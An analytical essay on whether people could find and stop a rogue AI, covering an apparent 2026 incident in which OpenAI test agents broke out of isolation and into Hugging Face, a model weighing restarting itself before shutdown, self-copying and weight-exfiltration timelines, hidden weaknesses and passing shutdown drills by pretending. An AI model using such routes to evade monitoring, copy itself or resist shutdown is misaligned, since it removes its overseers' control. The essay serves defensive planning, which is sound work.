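The Chinese news site ifeng's *After Learning of Its Shutdown, an OpenAI Internal Model Considered Restarting Itself* (2026) describes a case outside a test. A model assisting an OpenAI researcher read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up a job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. Instead it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, then moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't regard this as misaligned, but said that a model preparing for shutdown could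 make other failures worse.

### Checking an AI's motives

People who favour hardware limits can accept most of this and still reply that nobody can verify a superintelligence's motives. Thornley notes that developers could reward an agent for leaving its shutdown button alone until it always did so in training. The agent might have learned a general aversion to interfering with the button, or only an aversion to the methods of interfering that the developers had tested. The aversion might also be too weak to survive a much greater temptation than any in training. Thornley thinks no one understands AI systems well enough to tell.

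Behavioural tests don't settle the question either. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. Their tests also cover only goals that people gave the model, not any it might have acquired in training. A model may also recognise the test. When the researchers asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation, the average estimate was about 95 per cent or higher for the two sets of benchmark tasks, and 79 per cent for the developers' conversations. An AI with bad motives could behave well until it was powerful enough to avoid correction, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".

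How much hardware controls matter depends on how confident people can be in the system's motives. Suppose developers are 90 per cent confident that a superintelligence has good motives, and their hardware controls would hold against a hostile one half the time. The controls then cut the chance of losing control from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If the developers could justify 99.9 per cent confidence, the same controls would reduce it by only 0.05 percentage points. Good motives would protect people better than these controls could, but nobody can yet justify that much confidence in them.

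Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that failing to make an agent corrigible seemed reason enough to abandon a project. Three of the paper's four writers worked at MIRI, which in 2025 drafted its treaty to limit the hardware.

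## Can a running system be found and stopped in time?

To stop a running AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, find where the system is running, agree to stop it and shut it down. The AI can survive this by starting just one working copy on a machine they don't know about. If that takes six hours and the people need two days, the shutdown will stop the original but miss the copy.

In a study that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues considered whether US authorities could stop an AI by cutting off its electricity. They concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law."

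### The ladder of responses

Cutting the power is the last of six responses in the study, because it is the least precise and the most costly. Each one could fail for its own reasons:

| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
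| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the AI from the network or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
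| 5 | Force other companies to disconnect the network | Internet carriers, exchanges, the landlord of a shared building | There are many companies to reach, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues see signs that AI agents can already get past the first two rungs. In tests, agents may have evaded monitoring, and they have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

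To show how the higher rungs could fail, the study describes an AI that is only moderately dangerous, because officials might ignore the law if civilisation were at stake. In its scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

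The firm doesn't notice, because the agent feeds it false logs. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't work, because it has created more under the firm's billing account and nobody has a full list. The model's developer can't help, because the licence gives it no control over the retrained agent or the machines. The remaining option is the data centre's operator, and if the operator won't act voluntarily, the authorities have to go to court.

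The quickest solution would be for the firm to ask the data centre to switch off its machines. But the firm's logs show nothing wrong, so it might well dispute the accusation first.

### Why the grid is a weak backstop

Utilities regularly disconnect customers who don't pay, and they cut off whole districts to protect the grid. But Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency caused by what its computers are doing. The drafters of those rules did not imagine that a computing facility might endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere before then.

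Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail. Besides several legal and institutional uncertainties, these include the difficulty of locating the AI and on-site backup power. They cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, as designed. When a power-line fault disturbed the grid in northern Virginia in July 2024, about 60 data centres switched to their own supplies almost at once. The grid operator's main worry was the sudden drop of some 1,500 megawatts in demand.

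Many sites store enough fuel to run their generators for a day or more after losing grid power. An operator willing to turn the generators off sooner would also be willing to switch off the servers. So a grid cut is mostly useful against an operator who refuses to cooperate, and that operator can keep the generators running. Colgan and colleagues reasonably call a grid cut a weak backstop, and think the realistic way to compel a shutdown is through the courts.

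Legislators could remove the legal obstacles quite quickly if they wanted to. The kill-switch bills in Congress would give officials clearer authority, but whatever the law, someone would still have to find the AI and shut down the generators.

### Several failures at once

Authorities would need to cut the power only if the earlier responses had failed. The study gives four ways that could happen:

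- the developer refuses to act, for commercial or legal reasons;
- the developer can't stop the system because it is acting on its own;
- the system has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it;
- people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

An ordinary accident would rarely cause all four failures at once, but a hostile AI would try to, for example by breaking into the computers that would carry out a shutdown order. One deception might cause several of the failures. In the study's scenario, the false logs mislead the firm's monitors, and they would also give its managers a reason to refuse a shutdown order and its lawyers evidence to show a judge.

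This is a good reason to distrust any plan whose safeguards all rely on the same information. A data centre could measure its power use and network traffic with separate instruments that the AI can't reach, as arms-control researchers suggest for detecting human cheating. Those instruments might show that the logs were false, though they wouldn't reveal what the AI wanted.

### The Hugging Face incident

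The best evidence of how long these steps take comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited unknown flaws in an internal software service that let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

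OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier. The main dates, mostly from OpenAI's technical report, are these:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test, but those on call advise that the test needn't stop |
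| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the software service. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raises an alert at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
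| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the research model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it found later |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to pick out serious security alerts. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. By then they had been inside for about two and a half days.

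The agents worked much faster than human investigators could follow. *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's later analysis, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face needed AI to analyze the records, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It had to run GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. Anyone planning to investigate a rogue AI should make sure beforehand that they have a model that will help.

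OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was the source of the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials during their own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach affected its data.

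### How long it took to stop the agents

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven and a half days after they regained internet access on 8 July. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. During those hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. These agents were looking for test answers, but a hostile AI with the same access might have tried to keep staff from seeing what it was doing before they could stop it.

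The last shutdown came ten days after the first alert on 19 July. Ten days slightly overstates the difficulty, because the last version was little used and OpenAI was by then shutting down a whole family of models as a precaution. Still, OpenAI ran the models itself, wanted them stopped and needed nobody's permission. The authorities in the Brown scenario would have none of these advantages.

Much of the earlier delay came from people misjudging the evidence, which better sensors alone wouldn't have fixed. The June alert worked, and the staff who investigated it found the message board but misjudged how serious it was. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the agents' communication meant.

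In some ways the incident was also easier to deal with than a real escape. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to survive. They discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, where some called themselves a "swarm". Others objected that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Although the agents had reached other companies' machines, the models were still running in OpenAI's own tests, so the company could stop the agents by stopping those tests.

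Anthropic also had gaps in its monitoring. The Office of Rep. Lieu notes that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had broken into outside companies. An outside supplier had left the models with internet access they shouldn't have had, so they didn't need to find a new flaw to get out. Anthropic discovered the cases only through this later review.

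### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models and held back its largest planned run of that kind. It is also moving tests to more isolated environments with tighter limits on internet access. It now requires a second AI to monitor the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and it wants shutdown to eventually be automatic for all severe problems.

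Thirty minutes would be much better than eleven days. At the pace of the July attack, the agents would still take about 80 actions in that time, so automatic shutdown makes sense for the worst alerts. It would sometimes stop legitimate work by mistake, which would do little harm in an internal test but much more if hospitals were using the model.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test of how the monitoring would handle something new, because OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Monitoring a model's reasoning also works only if the model writes down what it really intends. These models did, but a superintelligence that knew about the monitor might not.

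The attack spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

### Copying to other machines

In July, the model stayed where OpenAI could stop it. Colgan and colleagues concede that their analysis covers only an AI that can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They think a shutdown is unlikely to work if the AI can move faster than people can detect it and order one. They add that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

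That last claim needs qualifying, because an agent has two parts. One is a fairly small program that sends instructions, stores notes and uses tools. It can move between ordinary computers in seconds, and Hugging Face described the attackers' control system as "self-migrating". The other is the model that does the reasoning. If the program still sends its requests to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the agent by stopping the model, wherever the program has gone. The agent escapes this shutdown only if it also copies the model's weights or finds another model that can do the same work.

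Tests suggest that by April 2025, models had many of the skills they would need to spread across the internet. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models with downloadable weights could start a separate working copy of themselves. Both already had access to their own files, and one succeeded in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on individual steps in this process. The best models could often rent computers and steal weights that had only simple protection, but they had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

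Those results are old, and the July incident shows how much better models have become at breaking into well-defended systems. The tests measured whether a model could copy itself, but anyone planning a shutdown also needs to know how quickly it could do so.

### What a copy needs

A model's size gives a rough minimum for the number of chips needed to run it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need nine chips. The model also needs working memory, but two ordinary servers with eight chips each would be enough. The leading developers don't publish the size of their models, but one with 10 trillion weights would need at least 125 H100s at one byte per weight, or 63 at half a byte.

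The AI could rent that many chips. At $3 an hour per chip, 16 chips would cost $48 an hour and 125 would cost $375. The agent in the Brown scenario could easily pay that out of its consulting fees. The copy would be hard to find afterwards because it would look much like any other customer's work.

The AI would also have to send the weights out of the building. The time this takes depends on the speed of the connection:

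| Size of the weights | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 gigabytes | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours | 6 days |
| 10 terabytes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |

These times cover only the transfer. The AI would first have to gain access to the weights, which might take much longer, and then obtain chips and get the copy working. But on a fast connection, even the larger transfer could finish in less than half the time OpenAI's staff took to begin stopping the tests on 19 July.

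Judging by the last column, operators could defend against escape fairly cheaply by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Written answers are tiny compared with the weights, so a slow connection can still carry a lot of useful work. At 10 megabits a second, copying out the larger model would take three months, so even OpenAI's eleven and a half days would have been soon enough. A commercial service that answers millions of people would need a higher limit. The AI might also compress the weights, find a connection that nobody had limited, or persuade an employee to carry out a disk. The limit also has to be in equipment that the AI can't reprogram, so operators couldn't rely on the kind of software that the agents took over in July.

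### If the system has already spread

Once copies of an AI are running worldwide, the options for stopping it are much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and that it has spread worldwide or is likely to. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, so the study provides no evidence against them.

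The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires and circuits. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes a 1962 test in which the United States set off a 1.45-megaton bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away. At its peak, a pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components connected to it.

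Computers in data centres might survive, though. A windowless building with metal siding would make the pulse ten times weaker, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would therefore take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

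The harm to people could be enormous. Long cables pick up more of the electromagnetic pulse than short ones, so the pulse might wreck the power grid but leave well-shielded servers working. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, which might recover from shielded machines or backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. Even then, nobody could know beforehand whether it would work.

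Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very difficult in practice. Vermeer discusses interfering with the routing system that directs traffic between networks, disrupting the domain name system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting equipment. The internet has no central switch, and its networks can often reroute traffic when a connection fails. Undersea cables carry 97 per cent of the world's internet traffic, according to *How to kill a rogue AI*, but there are too many of them to cut. Disrupting domain names might hardly affect an AI that had saved the numerical addresses it needed.

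A successful internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but it wouldn't stop a copy that was already running. It would also severely disrupt essential services and leave the people trying to organise a response without internet access.

The third option is to send specialised AI after the rogue one. Besides hunter/killer systems, Vermeer considers "digital vermin", programs that would spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power. This approach would be much more precise than a nuclear explosion and might leave most of the internet working. But nobody has shown that such programs would defeat a sophisticated AI, and people might lose control of them. A program powerful enough to stop a superintelligence could also be just as dangerous as the superintelligence itself.

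Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a situation is therefore paramount. He calls the analysis preliminary, but a little more research would not remove the obstacles he describes.

People would also have to judge whether the situation was recoverable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes disasters in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". An enormous sacrifice might be justified in the first case, but in the second, wrecking the power grid would only add to the damage. For the second case, Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience immediately to limit what an AI could attack. Telling the two cases apart during the emergency would be very hard, especially if the AI was hiding some of its copies.

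### What would settle the question

Researchers could replace much of this guesswork with measurements, and timed shutdown drills would be the most useful. The clock should start with the AI's first suspicious action, because most of the delay in July came before the decisive alert. It should stop only when staff have confirmed that every copy is down. Some drills should take place at weekends without warning, on machines rented from another company. A team playing the AI could feed the staff false logs, or phone them and pretend to be a manager cancelling the shutdown.

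Governments would also need an inventory of the sites that can run a frontier model. It should list how many chips each site has, who can disconnect them, how long the backup power lasts and whom to call at any hour. Cloud companies could supply much of this now. The inventory would miss smuggled and hidden chips, but officials could estimate how many by comparing it with manufacturers' sales records. A list covering 95 per cent of capable sites would give a search a good place to start, but governments could hardly promise to shut down every copy if half the sites were missing.

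Finally, testers should measure how quickly current models can copy themselves despite realistic security. They could do this safely by building a sealed replica of a data centre and its surroundings, with a meaningless file the size of a real model's weights inside the data centre. The model would have to reach the file, move it out and start a harmless program on enough chips elsewhere in the replica to run a real model. Testers would time each step separately so that operators could see which one was worth slowing down.

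Operators should then compare the slowest drill with the fastest copy. If the slowest drill took two hours and the fastest copy took ten, they would have eight hours to spare with that model. They would need to measure both again before running a stronger model, though a superintelligence might deliberately copy itself slowly in the test.

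## Can people check hardware against a system that outclasses them?

Any plan to limit or stop an AI relies on equipment that works as people think it does. The chip has to check its licence, the sensor has to report what it measures, and the switch has to cut the connection. Inspectors can be fairly sure the equipment does these things if the people who might tamper with it are no cleverer than they are. If a superintelligence might have tampered with it, they would be looking for tricks they might not understand even if somebody explained them.

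### Threat models stop at governments

The main published designs all assume human opponents. The most dangerous attacker Petrie considers is a government that has the chips in its own laboratories, may have helped design or make them, and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Baker and colleagues want checks that work against states determined to hide a violation. Petrie and Aarne treat an AI company under domestic regulation as a "covert" adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. None of them describes an attacker that is better at engineering than everyone on the inspectors' side.

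Treating a superintelligence as a very capable government is partly right, since a government already has thousands of experts, good laboratories and plenty of time. But the designs also rely on human weaknesses that an AI may not share. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might talk. A superintelligence could put thousands of copies of itself to work, and perhaps none of them would talk, although some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did object.

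Tamper-evident hardware also relies on the threat of punishment. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is good enough for checking what a developer has done, because widespread tampering would be discovered. That prospect deters a company, which can be fined afterward, but it wouldn't deter a superintelligence that expected to be out of reach before anyone inspected the seals.

The hardest problem is an attack that nobody on the inspectors' side has thought of. Petrie's countermeasures cover the known kinds of attack, which may be enough if the attacker knows roughly what the defender knows. Cryptography offers some evidence of what happens when the attacker knows more.

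### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

Licences, attestations and signed firmware all rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and seem very hard to solve. In an elliptic-curve signature, for example, the authoriser picks a secret number and calculates a public key from it in a fraction of a second. Anyone who could work backwards from the public key to the secret number could forge licences. Cryptographers believe this is hard because many able people have tried and failed, but nobody has proved it. Those failures are weaker evidence that an attacker more capable than all of those people would also fail.

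HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher working with the model wasn't a specialist in that kind of cryptography. HAWK is based on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited. Experts had thought breaking the smallest version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but it now takes about 2³⁸, 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had believed. The damage was small because no product used HAWK.

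The next discovery affected cryptography that people do use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography protecting the internet is weaker than people thought. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. British officials have also confirmed the discovery and played down the immediate danger, according to Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

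Neither company named the algorithms, but outsiders can probably guess which they are. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) published a list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". RSA, an older method, might do as a stopgap. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the Chrome browser is about to stop trusting certain important certificates that use P-256, one of these curves, while still trusting ones that use 2,048-bit RSA. By the usual estimates P-256 is the stronger of the two, so the change suggests that someone knows of a weakness in P-256. Both writers are relying on indirect evidence, and neither can tell how serious the weakness is.

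Much of modern cryptography is unaffected. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In November, however, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice those standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, finds that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The group still thinks it reasonable to expect the attack to improve.

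People know about all these weaknesses because companies looked for them and reported what their models found. A superintelligence that found one by itself could keep the weakness secret until it needed to use it.

Chip designers also have to plan far ahead. Chips with new locks might not be widespread until the 2030s, by the estimates in Ansari's survey, and they would then run for years. Anthropic writes that in a single year, language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. An algorithm that engineers wire into a chip in 2027 might have to stay secure through ten more years of similar progress.

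### Checking an attack is easier than checking a defence

Claude Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. That version scrambles the data seven times instead of ten, and the attack is still completely impractical. The model took about a week to find it. Two Anthropic researchers, who weren't cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

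The HAWK attack was much easier to check because people could run it. The cryptographer Matthew Green draws the same distinction in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). If an attack recovers real keys in a few hours, its discoverer can share the code for anyone to run. For a subtler improvement, a computer-checked proof can help, but experts often still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

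So an AI that outclasses inspectors can still help them, because it can demonstrate any hole it finds in a lock. Its report that it found none is much weaker evidence. When Anthropic's researcher first set the model to work on AES, it replied that "there's nothing easy to find". It found the new attack after a few messages urging it to look for original ideas. It may have given up too soon the first time, but an AI hiding a weakness for its own use could give the same answer. A proof that there is no hole would be better evidence, though it would apply only to the chip as modeled.

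### Which parts of a chip lock would survive

A mathematical breakthrough wouldn't disable everything in a locked chip. It depends on what each part relies on:

| Part | If elliptic-curve cryptography fails | If all cryptography fails |
|---|---|---|
| Licences with elliptic-curve signatures, as in Petrie's main design | An attacker can forge them | An attacker can forge them |
| Licences with post-quantum signatures | Safe | An attacker can forge them |
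| Licences that use a secret AES key stored in the chip | Safe | An attacker can forge them |
| Licences that reveal part of a long list of secret bits | Safe | Safe |
| Attestations and firmware updates | An attacker can forge those that use elliptic curves | An attacker can forge them |
| Allowance counters, tamper sensors, fuses and power switches | Still work | Still work |

In the last row's case, the counter in a block would still stop the chip when the allowance ran out, but forged licences would keep refilling the allowance.

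Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, though the paper doesn't name a curve. Petrie also recommends mixing in other kinds of block, which could work well even in small numbers. Suppose 9,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks use elliptic curves, and that method fails. The other 1,000 would still spoil the chip's calculations unless they received valid licences or somebody physically disabled them.

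The blocks that use secret bits would stay secure despite any advance in mathematics, but the authoriser has to keep a copy of the bits. At 10,000 bits per block, the copy for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would take up 1.25 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary disk, and anyone who copied the disk could issue licences, so the authoriser would have to worry much more about theft.

How quickly people can replace a broken algorithm matters as much as which algorithm they choose. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the episode has made the ability to switch quickly the real test of readiness, and CIRG likewise recommends systems in which people can quickly replace a single scheme. Petrie's blocks don't allow this, because the public key is wired into the circuit and nobody can update it. A FlexHEG device could switch to a new algorithm,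 but it would accept only an update with a valid signature, so its owners would have to switch before an attacker could forge one.

Existing hardware has this problem. Many computers contain a small security chip that stores a secret key and uses it to prove the machine's identity. Garrett writes that most such chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Switching to other algorithms means replacing the hardware. Even if P-256 is broken, a stored key might still be worth having, because a thief could already extract one from the chip for at most tens of thousands of dollars. A new way to break P-256 doesn't help the thief if it costs more than that. It might still help a rogue AI a lot, because the AI could break the key remotely, without a laboratory.

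The worst case is that AI undermines all the hard problems at once. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green mentions both this possibility and a milder one called Minicrypt. In Minicrypt, which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described, some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption is impossible. Licences could still work there, since people can build signatures from such functions alone. One of the US post-quantum standards already does this, though its signatures take up about 8 kilobytes or more, compared with 64 bytes for P-256.

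### Hidden changes to chips

Strong cryptography doesn't help if the chip doesn't match its design. Designers describe a chip in a specialised programming language. Software turns the description into billions of transistors and wires, a factory prints them in dozens of layers, and other firms package the chip and mount it on a board. Somebody could make a hidden change at any of these stages. The change might add a circuit, swap one component for another, or alter how existing transistors behave without moving any wires, in which case an ordinary image of the chip could look correct.

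Inspectors can't find every change by testing the chip. Suppose an added circuit does nothing until the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. At a billion numbers a second, trying them all would take 585 years. Random number generators are especially hard to check, because an altered one can produce numbers that pass every statistical test but are predictable to whoever altered it. Petrie's blocks need unpredictable numbers to stop anyone from reusing a licence. Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are difficult to verify, and suggests that some blocks count their licences instead.

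Hardware controls that are hard to remove also tend to be hard to inspect. Petrie and Aarne note that spreading FlexHEG's hardware throughout a chip would make it harder to disable but also difficult for outsiders to audit. They suggest keeping the guarantee processor in a separate part of the chip, with a published design. A separate device added later would be easier to examine but also easier to detach, and the owners would have to secure another supply chain.

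### Tools that may be compromised

In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave a lecture on why reading a program isn't enough to trust it. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into instructions for the machine. A compromised compiler could add a back door while translating. It could also add the same behaviour to each new version of the compiler. People could then read the source code of both the program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

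Chip designers depend on their tools even more heavily, because nobody can draw billions of transistors by hand. Some of these tools already use AI. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange parts of several generations of its AI chips, and Synopsys and Cadence, the leading makers of chip-design software, both sell AI design tools. Inspectors would also need software to compare a scan of a modern chip with its design, a task that no person could do and that software can't yet do reliably.

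The usual defence is to do the job again with an independent tool and compare the results. Two chip-design tools rarely produce identical layouts, so a third program would have to check that the layouts do the same thing. This works well if the checker and at least one of the design tools have not been compromised. Tools from rival companies are reasonably independent if the suspect is a dishonest employee, but much less so if the same AI model helped to write all of them.

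It would therefore be sensible to keep copies of today's design and inspection software on disks that no AI can reach. The software may have flaws, but a system that doesn't exist yet can't have put them there.

### How many chips to inspect

Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging them. Suppose that 1 per cent of chips have a hidden alteration and inspectors examine 300. If they always recognise an altered chip, the chance that they find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If they recognise only one altered chip in ten, each inspection has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one, and the chance that they find none rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent.

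A superintelligence might not need 1 per cent of the chips. If a hundred chips were enough to run a copy, it would need to alter only 0.01 per cent of a fleet of a million:

| Share of chips altered | Alterations that inspectors recognise | Chance that 300 inspections miss everything | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 5% | 300 |
| 1% | One in ten | 74% | 3,000 |
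| 0.01% | All | 97% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | One in ten | 99.7% | 300,000 |
| Any | None | 100% | No number is enough |

Taking a chip apart destroys it. At roughly $31,000 for an H100, 300 chips would cost about $9 million and 30,000 would cost more than $900 million. Governments could afford that if they thought the danger was real, but more spending wouldn't help with the last row. Sampling more chips reduces the risk of missing the altered ones by chance, but inspectors who don't know how to recognise an alteration will miss it every time.

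Design changes are easier to detect in one respect, because they appear in every chip. Inspecting one chip would be enough if inspectors knew what a correct chip looked like. Changes in only a few chips would most likely come from someone swapping chips after manufacture, so inspectors should sample chips already installed in data centres and choose them by rolling dice instead of using a computer.

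### What a shutdown drill can't test

Shutdown drills test equipment and staff well, but they can't show how a resisting system would behave in a real shutdown, because it could obey every practice one.

Suppose the operators think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI would resist a shutdown that mattered. They run 300 drills and it obeys every time. A cooperative AI would have obeyed all 300 times, and so would a patient hostile one, so the operators should still think the chance is 10 per cent. The drills could expose only a hostile AI that was too impatient or too clumsy to pretend.

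Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen as an example of this kind of deception among humans. Dozens of employees were involved in changes that let the company's diesel cars pass emissions tests. The software recognised test conditions and reduced the pollution while they lasted, so more tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the cheating by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

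Operators could copy this by making drills look like the real thing. If 99 shutdowns in 100 were unannounced drills and the AI couldn't tell them from the real one, it would have to risk revealing itself 99 times to resist the one that mattered. This is a strong argument for unannounced drills, but the AI may still pick up clues from the operators, since a team about to delete a system permanently probably behaves differently from one that will soon restart it. An AI may also obey every temporary shutdown and resist only a permanent one. If it can watch the drills, it also learns how the shutdown works.

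### Devices simple enough to check

The most promising answer is that people don't need to understand a superintelligence, or even its chips, to check a simple device that controls them. Anyone can see whether a cable is unplugged. An electrician can take apart a circuit breaker, understand every piece and measure whether any current still flows. A superintelligence may know far more about electricity than the electrician, but a breaker has few places to hide anything.

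People can also test simple devices completely. A panel of 16 switches has 65,536 possible settings, and a machine that tried one a second would finish in about 18 hours. This works only if the panel has no memory, so that its behaviour depends entirely on the present settings. A chip with gigabytes of memory has far too many states to try.

Another advantage of old devices is that a superintelligence built in 2030 can't have tampered with the manufacture of a relay in 1995, though it might get somebody to tamper with the relay afterwards. Old chips also have transistors large enough to see through an ordinary microscope. The 6502, a processor used in home computers in the late 1970s and 1980s, has about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its entire circuit from microscope photographs. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, which are far too small to see this way.

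A data centre can't run a modern AI on old chips, but it could put simple devices around the new ones. Breakers could control the power and mechanical meters could measure it. An old, slow network link could limit how much data leaves the building, because software can't make the link faster than its electronics allow. A one-way optical link, with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, could carry records out without letting commands in.

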